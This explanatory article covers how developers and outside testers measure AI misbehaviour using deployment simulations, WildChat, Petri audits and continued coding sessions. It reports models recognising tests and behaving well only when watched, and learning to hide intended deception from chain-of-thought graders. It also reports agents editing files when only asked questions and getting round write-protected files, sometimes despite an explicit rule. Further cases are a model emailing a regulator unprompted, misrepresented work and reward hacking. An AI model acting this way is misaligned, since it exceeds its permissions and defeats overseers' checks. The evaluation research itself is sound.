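A developer that turns each failure it finds into a test, and then trains the model to pass, may fix only those failures. Suppose a coding agent oversteps its instructions in 100 of every 100,000 tasks, and these cases are spread evenly across ten kinds of situation. The developer finds two of the ten, writes tests for both and trains the agent until it passes every test. If the training fixes only those two, the agent still oversteps in 80 of every 100,000 tasks.

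Test scores and real behaviour can improve by very different amounts. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, failures on the self-harm prompts fell by 72%, from 4.7% to 1.3%. Williams and colleagues measured a smaller fall in the real rate, about 26%, from 5.0 to 3.7 per 100,000 replies. This comparison is uncertain because the older rate is based on only about ten cases, and the figures can't show whether training on similar prompts caused the difference. The sycophancy test added after the GPT-4o update is more encouraging because its score and the real rate fell by similar proportions.

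Training can also teach a model to recognise the test and behave well only during it. If a model reasons about grading or monitoring during a test, OpenAI suggests in the Astra card treating that test much like one the model saw during training. In both cases, a good score may not carry over to ordinary use.

Training directly against graders that read the chain of thought carries a further risk. A model that loses reward whenever it writes that it is going to mislead the user could learn to be honest, but it could also learn to mislead the user without writing that it will. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's chain of thought, but it was still investigating why Astra had become better at controlling what it wrote there.

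Developers can reduce these risks by keeping some discovered cases out of training. They should hold out whole kinds of situation, because testing a model on a case too similar to one it was trained on isn't a fair test. OpenAI says the ExploitGym test comes close to this, because Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks but included no tasks built to imitate the test. OpenAI added this explanation to the card on 9 September, six days after publishing it, along with a clearer warning that finding no failures in a test doesn't show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

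### Checking a fix on fresh conversations

The developer can also check a fix by running a new deployment simulation, because it includes situations they didn't think to test. In the earlier example, the simulation would show cases falling from 100 to 80 per 100,000 rather than to zero.

The developer has to keep the sampled conversations out of training. OpenAI takes them from users who let it use their data to improve its models, so a conversation could otherwise end up in both the training data and the simulation. A grader that supplied rewards during training is also a poor choice for the final check, because the model may have learned to satisfy it. A different grader, with people reading some of the replies, would provide better evidence.

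Fresh conversations work less well for rare behaviours. Suppose a fix halves the real rate of a misbehaviour. To have about an 80% chance of detecting that change at OpenAI's 10% significance level, a developer needs roughly 39 cases from the old model and 19 from the new one. If the behaviour occurred in five of every 100,000 replies before the fix, the developer would have to simulate almost 800,000 replies with each model. With only 200,000 replies from each, the developer would expect ten cases before the fix and five after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Targeted tests are therefore still necessary for rare behaviours, even though they may exaggerate the improvement.

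Once the model is in use, the developer can check whether the fix also worked outside the simulation. For Astra, the new monitoring of outside use could show this, because it covers the customers' coding and browsing tasks that OpenAI's internal simulation left out. If OpenAI published the rates from this monitoring, outsiders could see whether serious flags fell for customers as well as for its own employees.

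## Can outside testers and other developers find the same gaps?

Outside testers can find some of the same gaps, but they must use less suitable conversations. A deployment simulation works best with a random sample of recent conversations, which usually only the developer has. OpenAI can't give its users' chats to a university or a government institute, and rival developers can't share theirs with each other. Lim and Neo (2026) point out in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* that for many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, nobody monitors real use on a large scale.

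### WildChat in place of private conversations

OpenAI tested whether WildChat, a public collection of chats, could stand in for its private data. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) built the collection by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their anonymised transcripts. It contains a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024.

Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 of these conversations at random. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply to every conversation, and the usual graders labelled the replies. OpenAI then compared the rates with those in its own production traffic, which no outsider could have done.

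There were good reasons to expect poor results. The conversations were two to three years old, and people who knew that researchers would collect their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects. Most of the chats were also short, so they offered few chances to see how a model behaves late in a long conversation. In the sample that Sheahan and Carroll used for a companion study, about 67% had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

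The WildChat estimates were still off by a factor of only 2.44 on average, according to Williams and colleagues, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. If the true rate of a misbehaviour is 50 in every 100,000 replies, an error of 2.44× gives an estimate of about 20 or 122, and an error of 1.75× gives about 29 or 88. WildChat can therefore show roughly which misbehaviours are common or rare, but it can't reliably show whether the rate of one has doubled.

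The WildChat simulation did somewhat better than chance at comparing models. For a given pair of the three models and a category of misbehaviour, its rates correctly indicated the better model 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The simulation on private data got the direction of change right in 74% of the 27 cases described earlier, although those cases cover fewer categories and different pairs of models.

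Outsiders might get better estimates if developers published the real rates for each model. Using GPT-5.2's real rates as estimates for GPT-5.4 would have been off by about 2× on average over the 20 categories, which is slightly better than WildChat's average over three models. But this method can't reveal a change in rates from one model to the next, and it doesn't work if a developer publishes no rates.

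### The companion study's figures

Sheahan and Carroll report larger errors than Williams and colleagues, partly because they also tested o3 and GPT-5. Their slightly different list of categories includes help with biological threats but leaves out evaluation awareness and sexual content involving minors.

| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models tested | 3 | 5 |
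| Average error, all categories | 2.44× | – |
| Average error, misaligned conduct, grader sees the chain of thought | 2.5× | 3.6× |
| Average error, misaligned conduct, grader doesn't see it | 3.1× | 4.0× |
| Correct choice of the better of two models | 63.9% | – |
| Average rank correlation between WildChat and real use, within a category | – | 0.57 |

Some estimates were much further off than the averages suggest. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, a factor of about 11. For a misbehaviour with a real rate of 10 per 100,000, that means estimates from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, compared with 0.91 for the main paper's forecasts from private data.

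Developers don't usually let outsiders read the full chain of thought, so it matters how hiding it affects accuracy. Accuracy fell modestly overall, but Sheahan and Carroll's error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Outside testers would also face obstacles that the experiment didn't include. OpenAI ran the WildChat conversations through the same safety systems as its real product, while testers who reach a model through the API may get different instructions, tools and safeguards. OpenAI had already validated its graders, while outsiders would have to build their own. Without the real rates, outsiders also can't tell which one in 20 of their estimates are badly wrong.

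### Failures that involve tools

WildChat worked worst for misbehaviour related to agent work. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group: misrepresented work, false claims of background work, fabricated facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealed uncertainty. They report that errors in these six were about 37 times larger than in the others.

That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6× for misaligned conduct, which covers eight categories including these six. If the other two had no error at all and the six were off by 37×, the ordinary average would be

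(6 × 37 + 2 × 1) ÷ 8 = 28×

The post doesn't explain the difference. A few extreme ratios may dominate one average but not the other. The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size, because predictions for the six categories were also significantly worse by a separate statistical score.

This weakness is serious because an outsider using WildChat would estimate the most common misbehaviours least reliably, and Challenging Prompts doesn't cover them either. The errors could be even larger for coding agents, because the real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, where agent work is much less common than in Codex.

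Calculator hacking was a partial exception. When GPT-5.1 continued the WildChat conversations, it used its browser as a calculator about as often as it had in real use, which is good evidence that even old public chats can reveal faults peculiar to a new model. But the researchers already knew what to look for, as in OpenAI's own audit.

Newer public data would help, but some of it may come from scripts. A later version, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, found huge spikes in daily conversations and users late in that period. This activity didn't look like ordinary conversation, so the study avoided most of it by using only chats from before September 2024. A tester who sampled uniformly from the whole collection could end up measuring how a model responds to a script rather than to ordinary users.

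### Ranking models from four developers

One advantage of public conversations over private data is that anyone can give them to any model. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers, including OpenAI. The researchers used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag replies containing any behaviour it judged misaligned, and ranked the models by how often their replies were flagged. They didn't use OpenAI's categories because developers differ on what content to forbid.

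They compared this ranking with one that Jan Leike of Anthropic published in January 2026, based on a tool called Petri. In a Petri audit, one model invents a scenario, plays the user and makes up the results of any tool calls, while the model under test responds over many turns. A judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic designed Petri to bring out serious misbehaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight, so its scenarios have little in common with ordinary chats.

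The two rankings were almost the same. Eleven models appeared in both, although Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some of their names from release dates. The rank correlation was 0.973, where 1 would mean identical order. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With 11 models, a correlation of 0.973 corresponds to Σd² = 6. That is the result if one model moves past two others and everything else stays in place, and it fits the report that 53 of the 55 possible pairs were in the same order.

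Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the WildChat and Petri results, and don't claim to know which is right. WildChat may pick up a general tendency to behave well that also governs a model's behaviour when the stakes are high. If so, easy-to-run tests on ordinary chats would reveal something about dangerous behaviour. Or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on ordinary faults, such as complying too readily, making things up or handling uncertainty badly. In that case, the agreement shows only that both methods measure general quality.

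The size of the WildChat sample gives some support to the more cautious reading. A failure that occurs in five of every 100,000 replies would appear in a sample of 10,000 at most about half the time, so the WildChat ranking must come almost entirely from common faults. Model age could also explain some of the agreement. Both methods showed similar trends over time, and any two tests on which newer models tend to do better will produce similar rankings. It would be more informative to compare WildChat with Petri's separate scores for deception, sabotage and so on, among models of the same age, than to compare overall ranks.

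Another problem is that the judge, GPT-5.4, may apply OpenAI's standards of good behaviour and so favour OpenAI's models. Sheahan and Carroll compare this to marking one's own homework. When they repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge, only five of 105 pairs of models changed order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. The agreement with Anthropic's ranking is better evidence that the judge didn't badly distort the order, at least for the 11 models in both rankings. A stronger design would use judges from more than one developer.

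### How realistic are Petri's scenarios?

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used such a design in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, averaging scores from an Anthropic judge and an OpenAI judge. They mainly studied whether models can tell Petri audits from real use. They showed each model a transcript of its own audit next to a real WildChat conversation and asked which was more realistic. Models that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit half the time.

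They then tried to make the audits more convincing. Before each step, the auditor drafted several versions of it, and a copy of the model under test criticised them and picked the one that looked most like real use.

| Model under test | Chose the ordinary audit | Chose the improved audit | Concerning behaviour in improved audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | rose |
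| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | fell |

The last column matters for any ranking of developers. In the ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour was drastic action that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing. The improved audits rarely set up such dramatic situations, and GPT-5.5 instead raised its concerns with the people it was working for. Sonnet 4.6 had refused blatant requests for harm but went along more often when the harm was part of routine work. A less dramatic test could therefore change which developer's model looks better.

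Making an audit more realistic doesn't always change its result. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. In audits for reward hacking, the share of comparisons in which the audit looked more realistic than real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly.

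### Continuing real coding sessions

Lim and Neo, of Neo Research in Singapore, started their tests from real work without access to private records. They used SWE-Chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions between programmers and coding agents. They took 100 sessions with no known misbehaviour and cut each one partway through. From there, an auditor model simulated the user and the tools, and steered the session towards a situation where an agent might exceed its instructions.

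They tested three models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, in three situations each, for a total of 900 audits. A judge compared some of the transcripts with other real sessions. It judged the continued sessions more realistic 42% of the time, almost the same as the 43% for the original sessions they came from. The figure for audits that Petri generated from scratch was 29%. The models never stated outright that they were in a test, but in five audits the model seemed unsure.

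One of the three situations closely matches a gap OpenAI found with private data. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, GPT-5.5 more often made changes when the user was only asking questions. Lim and Neo had the simulated user ask only questions, and Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Terra in 6. Some of these edits were trivial. A person who checked ten of the judge's decisions disagreed with three, all of which involved edits to comments or documentation.

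In another situation, the agent needed to change a write-protected file. Each of the three models got around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, perhaps because they took it for a fault. After the researchers added an explicit rule against changing such files, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Terra stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 sessions. Moonshot had reported that Kimi K3 could be excessively proactive, so the outside test, which used public data, matched the developer's own account.

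These figures aren't forecasts of real use, because the auditor steered every session towards the situation under test. The rate in real use would be

share of tasks where the situation arises × share of those where the model misbehaves

If users ask only questions in one task out of 50, Kimi K3's 31% rate would mean about 620 cases per 100,000 tasks. Lim and Neo measured the 31%. The developer can use its own records to measure how often users ask only questions, while an outsider has to estimate this from public sessions whose users may not be typical.

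There are two other reasons for caution about the study. The same DeepSeek model served as the auditor and all the judges, which may have affected the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Every session also began with Claude as the agent, so the models under test were continuing work that another model had started, as in OpenAI's forecasts.

### Real use at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

Anthropic also uses real conversations to assess new models, but combines them with tests differently. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 draws on reports and automated monitoring from pilot use, along with automated audits, a Petri comparison with other developers' models, and outside testing. Pilot use can reveal failures that arise over a whole task, but real people encounter those failures first.

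According to Lim and Neo, Anthropic also started some of its audits of Mythos 5 from internal Claude Code sessions. This is closer to OpenAI's method, since the model continues real work. But Anthropic chose the sessions instead of sampling them uniformly, so the results can't show how often a failure would occur in ordinary use.

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced another method, abstractive red-teaming, which searches for whole categories of user query that reliably make a model act out of character. It could uncover problems that nobody had thought to test for, though a developer would still need real traffic to learn how many users send such queries.

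Anthropic says in its card that Mythos 5 behaves better than other developers' models. Outsiders can't check that claim against real use without comparable rates from each company. Williams and colleagues have encouraged other developers to test how well public conversations predict their own models' behaviour. Until they do, it is unclear whether WildChat predicts behaviour as well for Claude or Gemini as for OpenAI's models, since all its conversations were originally with ChatGPT.

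The UK AI Security Institute solved part of the access problem by using its own staff's conversations. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) summarised the tasks in logs of the institute's work with Claude Code, then had models carry out the same tasks in a simulated environment built on Petri. They also asked models to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

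The models could still pick out the institute's actual safety tests, in which an agent at an AI company had a chance to sabotage safety research. The simulated environment was the same in both cases, so the models must have recognized the tests by the subject of the task, a problem that better tools can't fix. This result also suggests that some of Petri's low scores against WildChat are due to the subjects of the scenarios rather than how well the auditor plays its part.

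Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, which included an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. They used the real logs to check how realistic their tests were, but didn't estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary work. In principle, any organisation that uses a model heavily could replay its own logs with a new version before adopting it. It would learn how the new version is likely to behave in its own staff's work, which may be what it most needs to know.

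Developers can also let outsiders examine private records under an agreement. After Claude models reached the open internet by mistake during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to internal transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR, and the agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. These transcripts come from tests, so they raise fewer privacy concerns than customers' chats. A similar agreement for a deployment simulation could let an outside group choose the sample, run the graders inside the company's systems and publish only the rates.
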